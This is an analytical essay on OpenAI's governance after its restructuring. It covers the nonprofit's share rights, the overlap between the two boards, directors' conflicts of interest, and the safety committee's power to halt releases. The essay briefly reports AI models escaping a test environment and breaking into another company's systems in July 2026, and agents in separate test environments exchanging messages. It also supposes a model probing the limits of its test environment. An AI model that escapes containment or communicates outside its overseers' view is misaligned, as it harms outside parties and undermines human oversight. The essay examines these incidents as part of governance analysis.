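The nonprofit's right to approve changes to Article III is probably the most valuable of these. *Not For Private Gain* cites that article as the source of the mission-only rule, which bars the company's directors from weighing shareholders' interests on safety and security issues. Investors therefore cannot repeal the rule without the nonprofit's approval.

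Other approval rights are weaker than they look. The last one covers only changes that hurt the Class N holder more than other shareholders. The exception for Class B stock lets the company authorise more of it, or issue it to pay for an acquisition, without the nonprofit's approval. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote on directors, so it probably concerns the shareholders' vote to remove them.

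These rights let the nonprofit block changes to the company's structure, but not run the business. They do not cover the annual budget, contracts for computing power, ordinary funding rounds or decisions to lobby against safety laws. The nonprofit can influence those decisions only through its power over the directors, unless its safety committee has authority over them.

California's memorandum also leaves it to the nonprofit's board to decide whether to give up the Class N shares, although the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it consents to an amendment that cuts the shares' rights. The directors who benefit from the arrangement, or who might want to end it, would make that decision.

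### The shareholders' power to remove directors

Investors cannot elect directors but can vote to remove them. Not For Private Gain, citing Article V of the certificate, reports that removal takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, and that shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under Delaware's usual rule, only the class of shares that elects a director can remove that director without cause, so the certificate gives investors more power than it had to.

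The nonprofit can vote its ordinary shares against removing a director. At the closing it held 26 percent of the shares, and other shareholders held 74 percent. A removal would need 66.7 percent of all votes, so if the nonprofit opposed it, 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes would have to support it.

This calculation assumes that the nonprofit's ordinary shares count in the vote. Not For Private Gain also assumes this when it says that those shares make removal harder. If they did not count, two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes would be enough for removal.

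The nonprofit's stake has probably fallen since the closing. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reported that investors had put $122 billion into the company, bringing its valuation to $852 billion. Their money would have bought about 14 percent of the company, reducing the nonprofit's stake from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent if it bought no new shares. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that the company raised another $11 billion in early November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would reduce the stake to about 22.1 percent.

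These are estimates, and shares issued to employees or in acquisitions would lower the stake further. OpenAI's page on its structure gives only the figures at closing. As a rough check, press coverage of the Musk trial valued the nonprofit's stake at around $200 billion, or 23 percent of $852 billion.

| Nonprofit's stake | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% (at the closing) | 90% |
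| 22.3% (estimate after the $122 billion round) | 86% |
| 22.1% (estimate after the November 2026 investment) | 86% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 10% | 74% |

Dilution weakens the nonprofit's protection fairly slowly. Even with a 10 percent stake, the nonprofit could defeat a removal that 70 percent of the other votes supported. Selling shares to pay for its charitable programme would reduce this protection, but only very large sales would make removal easy.

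Microsoft matters more to this vote than any other investor. At the closing, it and the nonprofit together held 53 percent, which left everyone else with 47 percent, well short of two-thirds. If Microsoft bought no shares in the later rounds, the two still hold about 45 percent, so a removal that the nonprofit opposes still needs Microsoft's support. Microsoft therefore has some influence over who stays on the board, even though it cannot appoint anyone to it.

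A stock market listing, which SmartAsset reports will not happen before 2027, would probably make removing a director even harder because many small shareholders never vote. If the certificate requires two-thirds of all shares, not just of the votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director.

Even if investors won such a vote, the nonprofit would choose the replacement, so investors could never install a majority of their own. The company now has nine directors, so investors could remove at most three in a year, and the nonprofit could immediately appoint three people with the same views.

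Not For Private Gain still warns that shareholders could remove directors whom they consider too focused on the mission. That possibility might make directors less willing to oppose investors, and the removal power does take some control away from the nonprofit. But removal requires about 86 percent of the other votes, so it is unlikely, and it seems a much smaller problem than who sits on the nonprofit's own board.

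### The same people on both boards

The nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors restrains the company only if the nonprofit's own directors are willing to use it. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the nonprofit "formally" holds its remaining rights, and OpenAI has drifted steadily towards an orthodox for-profit company since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit had nine directors, and eight of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, which left eight directors, seven of them on both boards.

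In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America, and Vince is chief executive of the financial services company BNY. Quartz (2026) linked the appointments to OpenAI's preparations for a possible stock market listing. The OpenAI Foundation praised their "disciplined governance" and wrote that their experience would be valuable as OpenAI served more businesses and people around the world.

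Vince was formerly chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for a board that has to consider disasters. But the announcement mentions no AI safety work by either man. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI made these appointments on 21 July, the day it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into at least one other company's systems.

Seven weeks later, on 9 September, the nonprofit added Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting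 observer. He is keeping his government post. According to a footnote in the announcement, as a government adviser he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors now sit on both boards. That is up from eight, but their share of the nonprofit's board has fallen from 89 to 82 percent.

The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano, the second such director, was appointed seven weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for having two. California's memorandum words the requirement slightly differently, saying that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

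If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI seems to have read it that way at first, since it promised on its structure page that a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit. If it means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano satisfies the requirement.

In its *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), the EyesOnOpenAI coalition accepted that OpenAI had met the requirement but called it the "bare minimum". It also suspected that OpenAI had appointed Christiano to improve its image after the July incident. That may explain the timing, but he is the kind of new, independent and expert director that Not For Private Gain had asked for. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have reduced the overlap by one more person, but would probably have done less to help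 the nonprofit judge a dangerous model.

A majority of the nonprofit's board is six, so Kolter and Christiano need at least four of the directors who sit on both boards to join them in removing anyone from the company's board. If the company's board had approved something reckless, those four would be judging their own board's decision, and might have voted for it themselves.

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who sit on the boards of both a parent company and its partly owned subsidiary owe their full duty to each. Two such directors had used the subsidiary's information to prepare a study for the parent, which was buying the rest of the subsidiary's shares. They had not shown the study to the subsidiary's independent directors. The court suggested that a committee of independent directors could have negotiated for the subsidiary.

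Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards have the same difficulty, since only their role at the nonprofit requires them to put the mission first on every issue. A director who thinks a profitable product has no safety flaw but is bad for humanity might have a duty to oppose it on the nonprofit's board and to consider approving it on the for-profit's board.

### What a divided board could do

The nonprofit's power over appointments could still matter if the directors who sit on both boards disagreed with one another. Dismissing a chief executive is a good example, because OpenAI has made that harder to do.

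In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Under bylaws from October 2025, a dismissal requires two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this analysis to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk.

The higher threshold would not by itself have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. Only three of the six directors then were non-employees (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), and all three voted to dismiss him. The bigger change is that the company's board now makes the decision, and its directors also have to consider shareholders.

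The company has eight non-employee directors today, so six would have to agree to dismiss Altman. If only five did, the company's board could not do it. But if Kolter and Christiano agreed with the five, they would together have seven of the nonprofit's eleven votes. They could use the Class N shares to remove one of the three opponents from the company's board. The five would then make up more than two-thirds of the seven remaining non-employee directors.

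If only four of the eight were in favour, the nonprofit would still have a majority of six, but it would have to remove two opponents. The power to appoint and remove directors therefore still matters when the two boards overlap. Using it takes an extra step, though, and in 2023 employees and Microsoft reversed the dismissal within four days. The power also fails if all the overlapping directors agree with management.

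If the directors do agree, the main effect of the Class N shares is to protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. Under the nonprofit's original bylaws, the directors chose their own successors. If that is still the rule, nine people can keep themselves on both boards, and investors who own more than three-quarters of the company have almost no way to replace them. That independence would help directors who wanted to put safety ahead of revenue, but it would also let directors with other priorities ignore everyone except the attorneys general.

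### The case for overlap

OpenAI says the arrangement is meant to make the mission and commercial success "advance together" and to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. According to press accounts, the 2023 board was badly informed about the company it controlled. Someone who attends the company's board meetings sees its plans, budgets and disputes early enough to object.

Overlapping directors can also act faster. If a model were found to be dangerous the day before its release, they would already understand the business and would not need long briefings. A fully separate board might lose time arguing with the company over access to documents. Executives might also treat separate directors as outside regulators and tell them as little as possible.

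The best argument for having some of the same directors on both boards is that the nonprofit and the company have the same mission, and that on safety and security the company's directors may consider only that mission. A person on both boards therefore owes no competing duty to shareholders when deciding whether a model is safe. But the duties conflict again once the directors treat a matter as a business decision, and the directors on both boards have a lot of influence over that choice.

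OpenAI already uses observer seats, which provide most of the informational benefit of sitting on both boards without the divided duty. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus any further information they receive about safety. Christiano is also an observer. If observer seats give these two enough information to oversee safety, they should give other nonprofit directors enough too. Observers cannot vote at the company, but the nonprofit does not need its directors to vote there because it can appoint and remove the company's directors.

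A few shared directors would also be enough to keep the two boards in contact. If four of the nine left the company's board, six of the nonprofit's directors, a majority, would have no duty to shareholders. The attorneys general require at least two such directors, and California's memorandum does not stop the nonprofit from appointing more.

### Who decides that a director is independent

California's memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides whether a director meets that test.

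OpenAI's page on its structure described every director of the nonprofit except Altman as independent. That may be accurate in the usual corporate sense, which normally means that a director does not depend on management. But an independent director still has to consider shareholders' interests, so a company's board could be entirely independent in this sense without giving the nonprofit any more distance from the company. The memorandum has no similar requirement that most of the nonprofit's directors be independent.

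Not For Private Gain objected that some of the directors OpenAI calls independent have relationships with it through other organisations. It also warned that the company's board might interpret the test of independence too narrowly, and called for the attorneys general to check the board's decisions. The nonprofit could do some of this checking itself, because it must approve changes to the company's governance guidelines, but nine of its eleven directors would then be reviewing a standard that applies to them.

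The company must also have three committees made up only of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. This keeps Altman off the committee that reviews executive pay, which is a sensible rule for any company. The nominations committee is a little odd, since only the nonprofit can appoint directors. Such committees normally propose candidates, so the company's board may in practice suggest the people the nonprofit appoints to supervise the company.

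The attorneys general dealt with the overlap mainly through training. Directors who sit on both boards must take an annual course on their duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The stated aim is to make sure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". But as directors of the company, they also have to weigh the shareholders' returns. The course could teach directors to notice which board they are acting for, as Not For Private Gain hoped, but they would still owe duties to both. An outside lawyer would have been a better choice to lead it.

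EyesOnOpenAI made a more serious allegation about independence in a letter to Bonta during the Musk trial. It said that text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, press release, 6 May 2026).

Microsoft has no legal right to choose a director, so any such influence would have been informal and hard to detect from the company's certificate. A board can ask a major investor for its opinion of a candidate without letting it choose, particularly if the board was trying to end a crisis. But if those directors needed Microsoft's approval to join the board, they owed their seats partly to a shareholder they were supposed to be able to overrule. The coalition asked Bonta to assess whether the nonprofit's governance provided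 independent oversight and to order a new valuation of its assets.

### The directors' outside investments

The May letter also accused OpenAI's leaders of judging its governance by what they personally stood to gain. A second letter that month concerned a purchase from Cerebras, an AI chip maker. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever as investors. EyesOnOpenAI later put the contract at $20 billion and dated it to about two months after OpenAI signed its agreement with California.

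Altman and D'Angelo matter most here because they sit on both boards. Brockman is an executive but not a director, and Sutskever has left OpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI argued that the holdings triggered OpenAI's own disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity can approve a deal in which a director has a material financial interest.

The argument about the policy seems stronger than the one about the statute. Section 5233 applies to deals made by California charities, but the buyer was a for-profit Delaware company controlled by a Delaware charity. Bonta would have to either show that the company's purchase counts as the charity's own deal or rely on the directors' general duty of loyalty.

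The purchase may still have been a good one. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power, few companies can supply it, and technology investors often own shares in several firms that do business with each other. The important questions are whether Altman and D'Angelo disclosed their holdings, whether they stayed out of the decision, and whether the price was fair. EyesOnOpenAI, which did not claim to know all the answers, asked Bonta to investigate the contract, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, and make OpenAI produce the documents.

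In its *OpenAI Report Card*, the coalition raised two more cases. It estimated that Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Most of that is a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been discussing power sales with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is also chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI counts among its "Frontier Partners".

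OpenAI has generally answered concerns about conflicts by pointing to its procedures, such as the stronger conflict-of-interest policy that its lawyers mentioned to Bonta in May 2025, before any of these complaints. California's memorandum commits OpenAI to "robust" policies of this kind. A well-run recusal process would be a reasonable defence in the Cerebras case, and probably in Taylor's, since he can leave the room when the board discusses Sierra. But promising to have a policy doesn't show that directors followed it on a particular contract.

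Recusal works less well for a chief executive with large investments in suppliers. Altman could recuse himself from a vote on buying power from Helion, but a decision to train larger models or build more data centres would increase OpenAI's need for power. If OpenAI halted a release or slowed training for safety reasons, it might need less of what these suppliers sell. That gives him a personal reason to prefer growth, even in decisions that do not directly involve a supplier.

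The conflict-of-interest rules OpenAI described in 2019 covered directors' stakes in the partnership itself. But a director with a large investment in a supplier can have a similar incentive without owning any part of OpenAI.

Other officials besides Bonta have taken an interest in these investments. According to EyesOnOpenAI, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

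## The safety committee's power to stop a release

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company's certificate of incorporation to make its board "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures and halt a release. Not For Private Gain called this "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring". "Total" overstates what is publicly known, because OpenAI has not published the two documents that define the committee's powers.

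### What the directors may consider

Suppose a new model would earn billions of dollars a year, but testers can't rule out that it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An ordinary PBC's board balances profit against the public benefit, so it could lawfully decide that the revenue justified a small risk. OpenAI's directors must ignore the revenue and consider only whether releasing the model would help ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

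Delaware lets a company limit its directors in this way. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the business unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The newsletter Obsolete obtained and published OpenAI's certificate, so investors can read the rule before they buy shares.

A shareholder with a large enough stake could sue directors who broke the rule, and the nonprofit owns enough shares to do so. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, suggests that such a suit would have a better chance than usual because the rule is in the certificate. Whitmer is a litigator who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statements.

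A director who thinks OpenAI must stay at the frontier to influence AGI can still count revenue as a means of serving the mission. The rule excludes one reason for releasing a model, but directors can approve the same release for another reason, and it is hard to prove which one they acted on.

Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require records, written at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. The memorandum does not require them. Lawyers could draft such records to disclose very little, but someone would at least have to write down a reason that an attorney general could later check.

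The rule also bars directors from considering the nonprofit's own financial interest, because the nonprofit is a shareholder. But its warrant pays off only if the company's share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain warned that this would bias the committee towards speed. A director could justify considering that interest by reasoning that more money for the charity means more benefit for humanity.

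The memorandum applies the rule to the company's board and the committee's members. It doesn't mention executives, who work under the board, so the rule should affect them only indirectly. But they make most of the decisions that determine whether a safety question reaches a director.

### Who decides what counts as safety

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues" beyond saying that they include everything the committee's members do in their official capacity. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, thought that if the members could define safety for themselves, "there's almost no limit" to the constraints they could put on OpenAI's releases.

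The committee's official capacity depends on the authority the nonprofit's board gave it in 2024, in a document OpenAI has not released. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

A matter can also fall outside the rule because nobody raises it. If executives present a decision to the company's board as commercial, the directors may treat it that way without discussing whether it is a safety issue. Members of the committee attend board meetings, as directors or observers, and could object, but most of a large company's decisions never go to its board.

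The mission-only rule covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". The committee has the narrower job of overseeing safety and security processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Some decisions could therefore fall under the rule without needing the committee's approval.

The safety committee would struggle to claim a veto over OpenAI's lobbying, because lobbying is not a practice of developing or deploying models. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues probably does cover some lobbying. If OpenAI opposed a bill requiring outside testing of its models, for example, that would be a safety issue related to OpenAI in ordinary English, so its directors arguably should not consider what the tests would cost shareholders. OpenAI could reply that the bill is a question of public policy, on which the usual balancing of interests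 applies. Even if the mission-only rule applies, it may have little effect on lobbying, since executives normally choose a company's position on a bill.

Release dates are much easier for the committee to control. It can block a model's release until the company has dealt with its concerns, even if a competitor is about to launch something similar. But management proposes the schedule, and a schedule that leaves only a week for testing limits what testers can find. The committee could set a minimum testing period for every major model, which seems well within its authority over "processes".

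Computing budgets are the hardest case because the same chips can serve customers, train the next model or run safety research. The committee could probably insist on enough computing power to test a particular model. It would have a weaker claim to decide how much the company spends on long-term safety research. Its claim to decide how many data centres the company builds would be weaker still, although the pace of construction affects how soon dangerous models arrive. The company's board would most likely approve both as part of an ordinary budget, with shareholders' returns in mind.

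Military work is another doubtful case. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed the company's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Supplying models to a military is a deployment decision, so it is hard to see a good reason for leaving the committee out.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024 as an advisory body. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman also served. OpenAI also appointed five of its technical staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

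OpenAI changed the safety committee's membership and powers in September 2024. Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), as did Taylor and the staff members. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would get regular reports on current and future models and on problems after release, and it would approve the criteria for launching models. It could also delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

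OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this power "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone. In February, OpenAI told governments that the committee "has the authority to delay a release", without mentioning the full board (OpenAI, 2025). The California memorandum is the clearest, because it gives the authority to the committee itself and states that the committee already had it.

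### Approving and halting

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the company, so a committee of the nonprofit's board could give the company orders. The company now has its own board, and a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another corporation. The memorandum therefore requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

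A right to approve a release is stronger than a right to object to one. If the company needs approval, it can't release a model while the committee is undecided, but if the committee can only object, the release goes ahead unless members act in time. The word "effective" makes it unclear which right the company agreed to. So does the requirement that the right be "consistent with current practice", because OpenAI had described the earlier practice as briefings and a power to delay.

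The contract would settle this, but it is not public. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy and promptly send any material amendments, so the parties can change the contract before telling California. Most of the people who would negotiate an amendment for the nonprofit are also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force.

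The power to halt a release is better established because it is written into the memorandum itself. The committee can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical research, hacking, and AI research itself.

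A chatbot could pass every test in those three categories and still encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general told OpenAI in September 2025 that its mission covered harms of this kind. The committee could halt the release of such a chatbot even if the company had followed its own policy.

The nonprofit's board created the committee and can presumably change it. The memorandum requires advance notice to the attorney general, but not consent, for material changes to the committee's authority. The members have even less protection, since the nonprofit can replace the chair without giving a reason. The memorandum required only that Kolter be chair on the day the restructuring closed and that any later chair stay off the company's board. A chair who halted a very profitable model would depend on his fellow directors to keep his position.

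The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent that it adopted unanimously on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the new committee. The memorandum quotes only one phrase from the consent, so outsiders don't know how many members must agree to halt a release, whether the full board can overrule them, or whether the committee can hire its own experts. It is difficult to think of a good reason to keep the voting rule secret, though OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold some safety procedures, since a detailed account of its security could help attackers.

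### How a problem reaches the committee

If a new model became unusually good at finding flaws in software, engineers would be the first to see it, perhaps because the model kept probing the limits of its test environment. The committee might then hear about it through the regular reports and contact with safety staff that OpenAI promised in 2024, but only if somebody recognised that the behaviour mattered. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw AI agents in separate test environments exchanging messages and did not understand the significance.

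The company then tests the model formally. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the tests understate what the model can do, the group will reach the wrong conclusion in good faith and the committee will receive a reassuring report. The committee has no known testers of its own to check the results.

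The group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model. Those leaders also brief the committee, so what the committee hears before deciding whether to stop a release is chosen by people who want to launch the model. OpenAI promised these briefings for "major" releases. A modest update to an existing model might not qualify, even if it makes the model much better at hacking.

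According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts. The jury decided the case on other grounds. Whether or not the allegation is true, a reviewing body is easy to bypass if it relies on an executive to say when a review is necessary.

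Kolter's observer seat gives him some protection against this. But it entitles him only to what the company's board receives, so it doesn't help if executives keep a problem from that board. The nonprofit can also ask for access to the company's models, research and employees, but its directors would have to suspect a problem to know what to ask for.

If the committee learns that a model is dangerous, it can ask for more data, require safeguards or halt the release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays. OpenAI has also promised to give the committee reports on how a model behaves in use after its release. The memorandum doesn't mention withdrawing a model that customers already have, though the term "mitigation measures" is broad enough to include it.

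An employee who relied on the Preparedness Framework to find out who could stop a launch would get an incomplete answer. The framework does not mention that the nonprofit and the company have become separate corporations with separate boards, or that the committee can halt a release that the thresholds allow. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025.

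### Part-time members without a known staff

Since Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, the committee has had two members who serve only the nonprofit, Kolter and Christiano. Three others, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sit on the company's board. If the committee has no other members and decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano need one of those three to vote with them to stop a release.

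The mission-only rule should make the overlap less harmful here than elsewhere, but it doesn't remove every conflict. For example, D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, so halting a release could affect his business.

None of the members works full time on the committee. Before Christiano joined, Whitmer said one could imagine a better team but that it was "certainly not crazy to think that this is quite a good one". He worried more about the workload, and thought it would be a "big failure mode" if four volunteer directors had to do the job without staff. A model's safety report can run to hundreds of pages, and a part-time director with a few days to read one will mostly have to trust the people who wrote it.

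The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to hire anyone for the committee, but it does require the company to provide, free of charge, whatever staff, research and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore probably have a staff now if the board wanted one.

There is no public evidence that the nonprofit, whose committee is supposed to check the company's safety decisions, has its own AI safety staff. Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and that the hires it had announced were for grantmaking and general operations. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety",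 and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

The committee already has access to OpenAI's safety researchers, who know the company's models better than any separate staff would, and it should listen to them. But their managers report to executives who want to release products, so a researcher takes a risk if she tells the committee that her bosses are wrong. Even five or ten people who worked only for the committee could read the raw test results and repeat some of the tests. The nonprofit can afford them, since it planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year on its charitable work.

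### Training and internal use

A model can do damage before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, at least one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. An order not to release them would not have prevented the attack, even if given beforehand, because the attack began during testing.

The memorandum's wording supports two readings of the committee's power over unreleased models. The committee's authority covers safety practices in model "development" as well as deployment, and its approval right covers the company's actions in that area. The committee could therefore argue that it can refuse permission to start a risky training run. But its express power goes "up to and including" halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that this makes halting a release the strongest measure available. The first reading seems better, because it would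 be odd to let a committee oversee development but give it no way to stop a dangerous experiment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly fills the gap. It requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability until it has suitable safeguards, and it also applies to models that only employees use. But the framework is a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework. If that promise still holds, the committee could refuse to approve a weaker version.

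In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first. The new policy applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because OpenAI designed the narrower policy for that law, the state would probably find it harder to enforce the first policy's stronger promises about internal models.

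### Stopping to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it, which goes much further than halting a release. It made this promise because its leaders feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

The attorneys general evidently cared about the Charter, which a lawyer in the Delaware office described to the *Financial Times* as "one of the key concessions that we got". The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview calls the commitment "binding", which is too strong, because neither state made OpenAI put it in the company's certificate, though Whitmer himself wished they had.

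Even if the certificate included the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, the promise would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI would have to decide that the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to AGI. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Executives who didn't want to stop could decide that the rival didn't share OpenAI's values, and a judge would be reluctant to overrule them. OpenAI has not published a plan for keeping the promise, though Not For Private Gain has repeatedly asked for one. The nonprofit's approval rights do not expressly cover changes to the Charter.

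The mission-only rule may be more useful here than the promise to publish the Charter. If stopping is an ordinary business decision, the directors must weigh the enormous losses it would cause shareholders. But the Charter presents the commitment as a way to avoid an unsafe race. If that makes stopping a safety issue, the directors are not allowed to consider those losses, and an investor who sued them for stopping would have a weak case. The rule doesn't require the directors to stop, but it partly answers Encode's objection that a for-profit company could not lawfully keep such a promise.

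The committee could keep only part of the promise. It could halt OpenAI's own releases, but nothing in the memorandum suggests it could order the company to lend a competitor its engineers and computers. The nonprofit would have to persuade the company's directors to provide that help, or replace them.

### The word "safely"

All of these duties refer to the mission, so it matters whether the mission includes safety. In its 2024 tax filing, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its mission statement. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the statement in nine years of filings.

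Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the change, argued in The Conversation that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. He also noted that California's memorandum does not indicate whether Rob Bonta knew about the deletion.

OpenAI's mission is set by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax form. Under the memorandum, the mission is the one "currently codified" in that certificate, and the company's mission must be identical. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* also relied on the certificate and pointed out that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. The 2024 tax filing is more accurate on that point than older filings, which described the mission as building AI.

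The 2020 amendment to the certificate defines the nonprofit's "specific purpose" as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, in nearly the same words as the new tax filing. Under the next sentence, the nonprofit "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology". Because the certificate permitted this work and did not express a legal duty of safety in those terms, OpenAI did not delete such a duty from its tax filing.

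Ebrahim's worry has some merit for the same reason. An attorney general would have to argue that an unsafe release does not benefit humanity, because she could not just point to the word "safely" and show that a director had ignored it. That argument is obvious for a catastrophe but debatable for a smaller risk that comes with large benefits. Helen Toner, the former director, testified that the original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News.

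When the Delaware Department of Justice announced that it would not object, it described the mission as benefiting humanity "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". This favourable reading treats the optional sentence as part of the purpose. It does not bind a court, but OpenAI accepted Delaware's conditions in the same negotiation and would have trouble claiming later that safety was never part of the mission. As for what Bonta knew, OpenAI's 2024 tax filing became public in November 2025, after he had signed the memorandum.

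## What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

In October 2025 the nonprofit kept its safety committee but gave up its rights to manage the company day to day, to own the profits above investors' caps, and to govern AGI. In exchange it received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, a warrant for more shares, and the special shares it uses to choose the company's directors.

### AGI and the new terms with Microsoft

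Under the old terms, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its new technology by declaring that it had built AGI. The nonprofit could then have decided whether anyone should sell the system at all. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had even more freedom, with "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and that it would refuse to license even a pre-AGI system if doing so was contrary to the mission.

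The nonprofit lost this right when OpenAI signed a new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts must also now verify any declaration of AGI. This check is reasonable because OpenAI stood to gain a lot of money by cutting off its largest investor. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that the two companies did not explain how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

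At first, a verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which otherwise lasts through 2030) and its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20 percent. Microsoft later announced an amended agreement that made its licence non-exclusive immediately. OpenAI will pay the revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. A declaration of AGI would therefore now change very little between the two companies.

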